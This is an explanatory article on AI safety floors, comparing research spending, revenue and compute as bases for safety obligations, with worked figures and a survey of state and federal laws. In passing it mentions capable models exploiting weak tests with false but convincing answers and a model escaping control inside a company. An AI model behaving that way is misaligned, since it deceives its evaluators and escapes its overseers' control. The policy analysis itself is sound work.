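# Tying AI Safety Obligations to Spending, Revenue, Computing Power or Measured Capability

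## What a safety floor is and what it can follow

A safety floor is a minimum amount or share of safety work that a rule requires an AI developer to do. Safety work covers testing models for dangerous abilities, research on keeping them under human control, and the monitoring and security that make misuse and theft harder. The rules target frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. A floor can be set in terms of money, staff or computing power ("compute"), and the best-known proposals of 2026 use compute.

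A safety floor can be fixed, or it can rise as a developer's models grow more dangerous. A rising floor must be tied to a measured quantity, called its index variable. Five candidates appear repeatedly in laws and proposals: research spending, revenue, the compute used to train a model, all the compute a developer uses, and the measured capability of the developer's models.

### Why a floor, and why one that rises

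Safety work uses chips and skilled staff that a company could use for other things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. Chips and staff assigned to safety research earn nothing from customers and bring the next model no closer. A company that raises its safety effort alone takes on the whole burden and may lose its lead to close rivals, whereas a common minimum burdens all of them at once. Voluntary promises have not solved this problem. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years.

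Safety work currently uses a low share of AI research compute at Anthropic, the only company with a published figure. Anthropic estimated the share at about 6 percent for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

A safety floor set as a fixed sum would soon become trivial. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. If a 2023 law had required the company to spend $43 million a year on safety, that would have been a tenth of its compute spending at the time. At the late 2026 rate of close to $40 billion a year, it would be about a tenth of one percent.

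A percentage avoids this because a constant share of a growing stock also grows. In Gan's scenario a lab's compute doubles every six months, so the compute in a 5 percent safety share does too. It is harder to say whether the percentage itself should rise. The argument for raising it is that more capable models can do more damage and slip past more safeguards. Gan's model instead supports devoting compute to safety early, because safety knowledge lowers every later risk. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy gives safety the most compute, relative to customers, at the start. The scenario begins once AI has automated coding, so it has little bearing on the years before. It also covers only 18 months and assumes that the danger ends after that. Still, if Gan is right about how safety knowledge builds up, a floor that requires little until the danger is obvious would forgo the early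 safety work that reduces risk most for the compute it uses.

Another objection to floors of any kind is that they measure effort, and a company can devote a quarter of its chips to safety and learn very little. One alternative that sets no quantity is a "duty of care", which US senators were debating in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The steps considered reasonable can become more demanding as the danger grows, but someone has to judge them company by company. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, favours starting with mandatory transparency, on the ground that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Supporters of a floor can reply that an auditor can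 count chips quickly, while a dispute over what is reasonable may take years.

### Three jobs for a number

A rule can use a number to set who it covers, how much a covered developer owes, and when that amount goes up.

A coverage test determines which companies an obligation applies to. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $490 million is therefore exempt from these duties, which apply in full to one with $510 million. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the purpose is to follow the risks of the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

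*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that a developer should devote, for example, at least 25 percent of its compute to published safety research. A developer with 100,000 chips would have to use at least 25,000 of them for that research.

A trigger determines when the required amount changes. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) calls for that same quarter of compute to go to safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many tests, and for a larger share at higher scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

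Some rules need no trigger. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional rules, such as a constant 10 percent cap on compute for AI research, from conditional rules that depend on a risk assessment or a capability threshold. Rules that officials adjust over time, without announcing in advance what would prompt a change, fall between the two.

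The three jobs require different levels of accuracy. For a coverage test, accuracy matters only near the line. If a regulator misjudges revenue by 20 percent, nothing changes for a company that earns $5 billion. When revenue sets the amount of the duty, the same error changes any developer's duty by 20 percent. A proportional floor also gives every company a reason to report less, because each dollar or chip left out reduces its duty, while a coverage test gives that reason only to companies near the line. A measure that works tolerably well in today's statutes may therefore fail when lawmakers use it to set an amount.

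### The general form

Most floors fit one formula:

floor = rate × base

The base is the quantity of which the developer owes a share, such as its research budget or its stock of chips. The rate is the share. Either can depend on an index variable, x, and so can both:

floor(x) = rate(x) × base(x)

For example, a developer's stock might grow from 100,000 chips to 400,000 in a year, doubling every six months, while its best model's ECI score rises from 170 to 210. The rule's rate would start at 5 percent and, where it rises, reach 25 percent by the end of the year.

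| Rule | Chips owed at the start | Chips owed after a year | Share of all chips after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, base frozen at the start | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.25% |
| Fixed rate, growing base | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Rising rate, base frozen at the start | 5,000 | 25,000 | 6.25% |
| Rising rate, growing base | 5,000 | 100,000 | 25% |

When the base and the rate both rise, their growth multiplies, so four times the chips at five times the rate makes the floor twenty times as high. A frozen base is easy to overlook. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 that research on aligning superintelligence would get, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The pledge was stated as a percentage, but it was a fixed amount because computing power secured later did not count.

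A safety floor set as a percentage must specify what it is a percentage of. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a lab might report its compute: 64 percent on capabilities research, 4 percent on other research (including safety), 4 percent on classifiers that screen for misuse, 19 percent on customers, and some idle. If all the "other research" counts as safety work, it makes up 4 percent of total compute but nearly 6 percent of research compute. The lab would therefore meet a 5 percent floor based on research compute but miss one based on total compute. Counting the classifiers as safety work too would raise the share of total compute to 8 percent.

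How sharply the rate rises with the score also matters. If it jumps from 5 to 25 percent at a single score, a developer with 400,000 chips must set aside another 80,000 for the duty after gaining one point, so it has a strong reason to stop a point short or to appear to. If the rate instead rises by half a percentage point for each ECI point from 170 to 210, it still reaches 25 percent, but each point adds only 2,000 chips to the duty, and a small measuring error has a small effect.

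### The five candidates and the terms behind them

Research and development spending is what a developer spends in a year to build and study its models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested it as one possible trigger for rules that apply to whole companies. Revenue is what the developer earns from its customers, in total or from AI alone. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Total compute is all the computing a developer does in a period, for research, training, safety work and customers. Measured capability is how well a developer's models perform on tests.

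Some drafters combine these measures. A proposed California initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists $500 million in annual AI research spending, $500 million in annual AI revenue, a training-compute threshold, company valuation, capital raised and headcount. However, training compute and capability are properties of a model, while the other measures describe a company. If a company's safety floor depends on a property of its models, the rule has to specify which model counts, presumably the strongest, and whether unreleased models count too.

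Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The count doesn't depend on how fast the operations are performed. The American state laws set their training threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, while 100,000 such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days.

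Inference compute is the computing a model uses after training, each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, incur much of their cost at this stage. A count of training operations does not include inference compute.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If better methods double it, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train can reach the same capability with 10^26. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. LawAI, a legal research organisation, cited both, along with heavier use of inference, as reasons why models below a legal threshold may come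 to merit inclusion.

A capability benchmark is a set of problems and a scoring rule that are the same for every model. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks. The evaluation group METR uses a different scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

### Four tests

All five candidates are proxies for risk, which nobody can measure directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training compute a very imperfect proxy, but one that developers and regulators can measure easily and forecast early. They consider capability a better proxy. Estimates of risk itself would be ideal in theory, but they judged them too unreliable to decide anything alone, and warned that limits on estimated risk may reward artificially low estimates. They advised using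 risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. Lifland and colleagues also treat a direct limit on risk, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month, as the best regime if governments carry it out well. They concede that because such a limit is subjective, it is more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

An index variable should therefore meet four criteria. It should rise when risk rises, outsiders should be able to check it, and developers should find it hard to lower without also lowering the risk. It should also be comparable across developers, so that the same value means roughly the same thing at a company that sells only AI and at one that also sells advertising.

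To check compute, Lifland says auditors must confirm that the chips they can see do what the company claims, and that there are no others they can't see. On cost, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, ask for a definition that holds up even when companies adjust or re-describe their work to escape it, and that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply. They note that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would meet both requirements. But it would give a company no credit for moving compute into safety, so they accept a more complicated one.

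Measuring the safety work that a developer delivers is a separate problem, and a perfect index is of little use if ordinary product research can pass as safety work. Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to classify research by requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all code and results from the compute they count towards the floor. A company would then gain little by counting capability research, because its rivals could read it.

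### What the law sets so far

None of the frontier AI laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted by early December 2026 specifies how much safety work developers must do. The laws use figures for compute, cost and revenue mainly to define which models or companies they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine frameworks, some binding and some voluntary, up to June 2026. All nine expect developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them.

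Tiered duties come closest to a sliding scale. SB 53 places some duties on any developer above its training-compute threshold and stricter ones on those that also exceed its revenue threshold, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). The EU's AI Act likewise adds duties for models above 10^25 FLOP. Crossing these thresholds adds new kinds of work but sets no minimum amount. Illinois's requirement for third-party evaluation also specifies a kind of work.

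California has since signed two laws on assessing AI. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The same announcement, of 18 November, only recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

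So far, amounts have appeared in proposals, one of which is now a bill. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which the legislature has not yet considered. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large frontier developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute, and that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could require a minimum share for risk mitigation. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. It would also review the bill's cap on compute for self-improving AI every quarter, according to Focal News's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). On these accounts, officials would decide when to change the numbers and would not be bound by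 a formula.

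## Tying safety duties to research and development spending

One of the earliest proposals for a minimum safety requirement was based on spending. In October 2023, researchers including three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate called on AI companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use, Insurance Journal reported. The version published in *Science* the following May included the same fraction.

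Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that training bigger models with more computing power, the method that has driven AI forward, won't solve the open problems of safety. More capable models are better at exploiting weak tests, for instance by producing false but convincing answers, and larger models are harder to interpret. Such problems need research of their own, some of which may require breakthroughs, but by the estimates they cite, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. Publication counts are only a rough guide to budgets, but a share this low probably means that safety research received little of the spending too.

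The one-third rule is stricter than it sounds. If S is what a developer spends on safety research and C is what it spends on all other AI research, the rule says

S ≥ (S + C) / 3, which is the same as S ≥ C / 2.

Every $100 million of capability research therefore requires $50 million of safety research. That fraction stays fixed as AI advances, but Bengio and colleagues wanted policies that automatically make other requirements stricter when models reach capability milestones.

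They gave no calculation for the fraction. Because they were making an appeal rather than drafting a law, they didn't define a research budget or say who would check it. Their list of eligible research is broad, ranging from detecting dangerous abilities to reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks.

### A billion-dollar line for whole companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a developer's annual spending should determine whether frontier rules apply to it. Their sample wording covers anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It defines AI research and development as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of making them able to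 do a wide range of intellectual work. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative, and they suggest variants that count spending on compute alone or combine it with research and development spending.

Including planned spending lets a regulator act before the money is spent. A company could plan to spend $990 million and then exceed the threshold, but the test also counts the prior year's spending, so the company would be covered the following January. This would delay its duties by less than a year.

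Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that companies change more slowly than the way they build models. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, used training compute to identify risky models. OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, improved because it was trained to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, even though it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The salaries, chips and data behind both versions would still have counted as research spending.

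They also point to dangers that can't be detected from a model's properties. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models may be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent and a weak model that knows something about biological weapons. Rules that cover the whole company can address all of these dangers. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts from the individual product, which stays the same after it leaves the factory.

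A high spending threshold exempts start-ups, and legislators without technical training can understand it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it would miss dangerous models that cost little to build, but they expect the largest developers to need their own rules even in that case.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do, so all this supports using spending only to decide which companies are covered. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 would have reached $1 billion in about nine days. Part of that computing served customers, but no plausible split between research and customer use would bring the company near the $1 billion threshold. Under a one-third floor, the choice of split would change the required spending by hundreds of millions of dollars.

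### Reading the figure from the accounts

Research spending includes costs that a count of operations leaves out, the largest of which is staff. Another is data. A developer that pays doctors and programmers $200 million to write and grade training examples gains a good deal of capability with almost no computing. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, note that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, so a developer can substitute one kind of data for the other depending on whether the law measures spending or computing. Their definition of development excludes human labour and hardware purchases, so their "cost" is a good deal narrower than a research budget.

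The sample wording may not cover security, because guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against thieves isn't obviously an activity "intended to develop or train" a model. Excluding security may be better. If it counted towards the base but not as safety work, a developer under a one-third floor would have to spend another $50 million on safety research for each $100 million it spent on guards and encryption.

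American companies generally record research as an expense in the year they do it, including salaries, contractors and the wear on equipment. Listed companies publish an audited total that a regulator could look up, but this total depends partly on how long a company assumes its chips will last. Suppose a developer buys $4 billion of chips, uses half of them for research and spreads their cost over four years. Its research expense from chips is $500 million a year. If it assumes the chips will last five years, the expense falls to $400 million, even if its research is unchanged. If a law counted cash paid out instead, the figure would be $2 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The sample wording uses "spent", which could mean either the recorded expense or the cash paid.

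The published total also combines AI with a company's other research. A firm that makes phones and sells advertising, for example, does not publish how much of its research spending goes to AI, and an unlisted developer may publish no accounts. A spending floor would therefore require companies to report their AI research spending separately and have that figure audited separately.

### The cost of a single training run

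Lawmakers first tried a narrower measure, the cost of the computing used to train one model. SB 1047 began with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Critics objected that the bill would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, and the drafters added a second condition. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

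The developer would calculate the training cost by multiplying the computing it had used by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid. On chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of full speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill covers the model. At $1 an hour, it costs $69 million and the bill does not cover the model, although it is just as capable. As prices fell, a model would need more computing to reach the $100 million threshold, which would limit the number of covered models, as the drafters intended. Inside Global Tech explained that a state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, which would only have been adjusted for inflation.

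New York's legislature passed a similar test in 2025. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used the same two figures but counted only the final training run, which leaves out failed runs, experiments and the computing that generates training data. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million. Its strictest duties applied to a "large developer", meaning a company that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Any company that trained a full frontier model already met this threshold, since one model cost that much. A company that only distilled other firms' models, at $6 million each, would have had to make seventeen to qualify.

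New York removed the cost test from the RAISE Act in March 2026, along with the coverage of distilled models, as Maldonado recounts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the replacement, a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated the change so that the two states would share a benchmark, according to the National Law Review. Nobody had tried the cost test in practice, because SB 1047 never became law and enforcement of the RAISE Act starts only in January 2027.

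### When several firms build one model

The cost of a training run is harder to attribute when more than one company trains the model. Suppose firm A trains a base model for $80 million and sells it to firm B, which spends $60 million on further training. The model has cost $140 million in total, but under the 2025 RAISE text the final run cost $60 million, and neither firm has a frontier model. SB 1047's $10 million test for later training would not have applied either, because it required the starting model to be covered already.

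Both texts treated a group of persons "acting in concert" as one person, so a regulator who could prove coordination might have added their costs together. That reasoning would not apply to an ordinary sale between strangers. The RAISE Act also passed a developer's duties to any buyer of full rights in a frontier model. This made the buyer responsible for a finished model, but it remained unclear how to add up the costs of a model sold before it was finished.

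Licensing makes it even harder to decide how much spending to attribute to a company. If firm A licenses its $80 million base model to ten companies for $5 million each, a regulator could attribute to each licensee the $5 million it paid, an $8 million share of the original cost, or the full $80 million. It would not be a mistake to use either the first figure, which is what the licensee spent, or the last, which is sixteen times as large and reflects the cost of developing the base model.

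Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer pays for to produce the final system, including purchased services and any "teacher" model whose outputs it trained on. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted cost of $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which it learned. They would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They would exempt freely available models, whose records are often patchy, but suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then download it for free. Two firms with an informal understanding could still exploit the exemption if one published a half-finished model and the other downloaded and finished it.

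Using a company's total annual spending avoids most of these problems, because each firm adds up its own spending for the year and no one has to decide which model an experiment was for. A $1 billion threshold would still miss three independent firms that each spend $700 million on stages of the same model.

### Lowering the figure without lowering the risk

A company can reduce its safety obligations by booking research as product work. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on capability research and $400 million on safety, exactly a third of the total. It then moves $300 million of model training into the budget for customer products, though the same people still train the same models. Its reported capability research falls to $500 million, so it can cut safety spending to $250 million and still spend a third of the reported total on safety. That total is now $750 million, which is also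 below the billion-dollar threshold.

If the law defines research and development by purpose, covering any activity intended to develop a model, a company can't exclude a training run by booking it under another heading. An auditor would still have to decide how to classify the work of an engineer who fixes a customer's problem in the morning and uses the fix to improve the next model in the afternoon. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that gives each activity's purpose, its cost and the calculation behind it. Tax returns offer another check, since existing research incentives encourage companies to describe as much work as possible as research. The tax definitions differ from anything a safety law would use, but a company that reported $2 billion of AI research to one agency and $900 million to another would need to explain the difference.

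Developers can also get computing power without paying the market price in cash. A parent company might lend its AI subsidiary 100,000 chips for a year and charge it $200 million, when renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion. Or a cloud provider might supply $1 billion of computing in return for new shares. A rule that counts only cash spending would leave out the share deal. Accounting rules do require the developer to record a cost for it, but if the developer is unlisted, that cost depends on a valuer's judgment of what the shares are worth.

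The abandoned cost tests in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act dealt with this problem well. They priced computing at market rates, so it made no difference who supplied the chips or how the developer paid. The same method could work just as well for a company-wide measure, but both laws left the assessment to the developer, and a floor would need an auditor to repeat it. The method works less well for custom chips that nobody rents out.

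Of the ways to avoid a spending threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan take moving work to an affiliate most seriously. A group that spends $1.5 billion could split it between two subsidiaries, at $750 million each. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Bankruptcy courts sometimes merge the estates of related companies, labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer, and banking law includes tests for common control. They also expect bad-faith attempts to stand out because there are so few companies at the frontier. A spending rule could borrow language from the revenue test in the amended RAISE Act. The New York State Senate text counts a developer together with every affiliate that controls it, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. That wording could still leave out a company in which the developer holds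 a large minority stake.

Relabelling ordinary work as safety research is the hardest form of evasion to prevent, because a company can leave its reported budget unchanged and meet the minimum with work it wanted to do anyway. Under the one-third rule, a developer with a $3 billion budget must spend $1 billion on safety. If it does $200 million of real safety research, it can try to make up the other $800 million by counting projects that make its products more reliable, since "robustness" is on Bengio and colleagues' own list. Chinese companies relabelled other costs as research when a tax cut depended on it.

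Casper and colleagues suggest a strict test for a related purpose, deciding which safety work developers may leave out of their reported costs. The work must serve only to reduce risks to society, must not also make models more capable, and must come with a justification that an auditor can check. Applied to a spending floor, this test would exclude most of the padding, but it would also exclude valuable work such as research on how models reason internally, which can both reduce risk and improve products. A looser test would count the chatbot team's work as safety spending. Any wording involves this trade-off, and an auditor with only accounting skills can't resolve it.

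### Requiring more than last year

Requiring safety spending to grow each year can make some of these tricks harder to repeat. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for safety and security research, open only to companies that spend more on it than they did the year before. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group, an advocacy organisation, took the idea to Republicans in Congress for that year's budget package. Companies would have to publish their findings, subject to security redactions, and maintain a public policy for managing risk as their models advance. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

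The size of the reward is unclear. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of the research spending, $10 million, as the amount of income that becomes exempt from tax. At the federal rate of 21 percent, that exemption would save the company $2.1 million, while a $10 million tax credit would save it the full $10 million. The eight qualifying fields are broad. One of them, research on effective interaction between people and AI, could include much of the design work on a chatbot.

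The requirement to exceed last year's spending matters more here than the credit does. A company that relabels $100 million of product work as safety raises its own baseline, so it must report even more safety spending the next year, and eventually it runs out of work to relabel.

A rule that safety spending must exceed last year's is weak on its own. If a developer's research budget grows from $1 billion to $3 billion while its safety spending rises from $100 million to $101 million, it has complied, even though the safety share has dropped from 10 percent to 3.4 percent. The rule would be more useful combined with a percentage minimum. Suppose a developer that owed and spent $1 billion on safety last year reclassifies enough research spending to lower its one-third minimum to $800 million. Under the combined rule, it would still have to spend more than $1 billion, which would remove most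 of the gain from reclassifying.

That combination would be harsh on a company whose research budget had really shrunk, so it would need an exception, and companies would then argue over who qualified for it. A developer that saw the law coming could also hold down its safety spending the year before, so that later increases would start from a lower baseline.

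## Tying safety duties to revenue

If a floor is based on research spending, someone has to decide what counts as research. Revenue is simpler because it is what customers paid. Every company already adds it up, and listed companies also pay auditors to check it.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups and would like the law to exempt them, has made the best-known case for revenue thresholds. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that lawmakers who want to spare small companies usually choose the wrong measure. A few well-funded researchers can spend as much on training as a large company. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller recalls start-ups that spent $100 million on training within their first year. Revenue comes later, when a company has a product and paying customers,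 and by then it can usually afford lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault also call revenue "more administrable" than training cost, which is hard to divide among the companies that contribute to a model. A revenue threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. Appenzeller estimates that AI chips became a thousand times faster in ten years, and inflation would take far longer to reduce the real value of a dollar threshold by the same factor.

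Appenzeller and Perault would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than its development. They recommend using revenue to decide which companies a law covers, as a way to tell small companies from large ones, but they don't argue that revenue tracks risk. They favour high thresholds, and suggest that the $100 billion in a Texas proposal would still separate start-ups from larger providers. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion, so that threshold would exempt one of the three leading developers.

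### Ability to pay

Revenue might also determine how much safety work a developer must do, on the ground that a company with ten times the revenue can afford ten times the work. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford, because it leaves out costs. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue that quarter and still made an operating loss of $567 million. A requirement to spend at least 5 percent of revenue on safety would have come to $850 million. If all of that had been on top of existing spending, the loss would have been two and a half times as large. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has also promised to buy computing for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time.

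Revenue can also understate how much a developer can afford. Anthropic has raised about $125 billion from investors, according to the research firm Sacra. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 with no product to sell. A start-up that can spend $100 million on training in its first year can presumably also pay for a safety assessment.

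### How revenue entered the law

California's SB 53 was the first state frontier AI law to tie duties to revenue. The bill's threshold started at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They reached that figure through bargaining rather than by estimating danger.

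The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a company's gross revenues in the preceding calendar year, including those of its affiliates, and defines "affiliate" as the amended RAISE Act does. A company above both the revenue and compute thresholds is a "large frontier developer". Out of Control's *More on SB 53* notes that the test counts revenue from the whole company, not only from AI. The definition also does not limit revenue to sales in California.

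New York adopted the same test when it amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' thresholds as "materially identical". U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act in June, which also set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

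Obernolte's next bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, relies much less on revenue. It requires only $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and relies mainly on a second test, which measures spending on AI development. Its highest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue over the same period. Officials could raise these figures by regulation but not lower them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

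Andreessen Horowitz thinks even $500 million may be too low. Appenzeller describes a company with only tens of employees that reached an annual rate of $500 million about 15 months after it began selling its product. Perault complains that California's threshold puts such a company in the same category as Google. The example is weaker than it looks, because an annual rate is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, while the law counts revenue from the last calendar year. If this company's sales grew steadily from nothing, its revenue for the whole 15 months was a little over $300 million. Even above $500 million, it would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained a frontier model, and a company that builds an application on someone else's model hasn't.

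California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. For the revenue tier, the department must check that the definition still applies to "well-resourced" developers, which is a test of resources rather than danger. It must also favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. A company can apply a revenue threshold before training because it already knows what it earned the previous year. Whether outsiders can verify that revenue depends on the company. Before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, outsiders had to rely on the company's announcements and press reports for revenue figures.

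### Dangerous models that earn nothing

A laboratory can train a dangerous model long before it has anything to sell, and it may decide never to sell the model and use it only to speed up its own research. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risk from such internal use. But a laboratory that keeps its only model to itself earns no revenue from it, so it doesn't have to send the summaries unless it and its affiliates have enough other revenue to count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but only after they occur. The legislature recognized part of this gap, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and leaving the matter to later legislation.

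Free models create a similar problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't take them back and may earn nothing from them. If its sales come from a small consulting business, its safety duties under a revenue floor would depend on how much the consulting earns.

For a conglomerate, a floor based on revenue would be too high. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising. A floor of 5 percent of that is $17.5 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Whenever advertising revenue grew, Alphabet would owe more safety work, whether or not its models had changed. A coverage test avoids this problem, since Google belongs on any list of frontier developers.

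Lawmakers could count only revenue from AI, as the proposed California initiative does in one of its tests. Someone would then have to decide how much of the price of a search advertisement or an office subscription is payment for AI.

### A year of Anthropic's sales

Anthropic sells little besides AI, so its revenue is a fair test of tying safety duties to revenue. Fortune reported sales of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion for the same quarter of 2026. Revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was over $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Fortune put growth from the first quarter at about 144 percent, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion.

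| Quarter | Revenue | Floor at 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $70 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.7 billion | about $235 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over $11.5 billion | over $575 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $850 million |

The floor would have risen twelvefold in a year. There is no scale for measuring whether the danger rose as much, but some parts of it probably grew with sales and others didn't. More customers mean more people who might misuse a model and more companies that depend on it. But the harm a thief could do with a stolen copy depends on the model's abilities, and so does the chance that the model escapes control inside the company. Those abilities come from training, so they can jump months before the first customer pays for them, and they don't increase when a thousand more firms sign up for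 the same model.

Anthropic's revenue kept pace with its spending on computing during 2026. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, on revenue of a little over $16 billion, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. A floor of 5 percent of revenue would have equalled roughly 9 percent of the compute bill in both periods. Revenue is therefore a passable proxy for size for a company that sells only AI and is growing fast.

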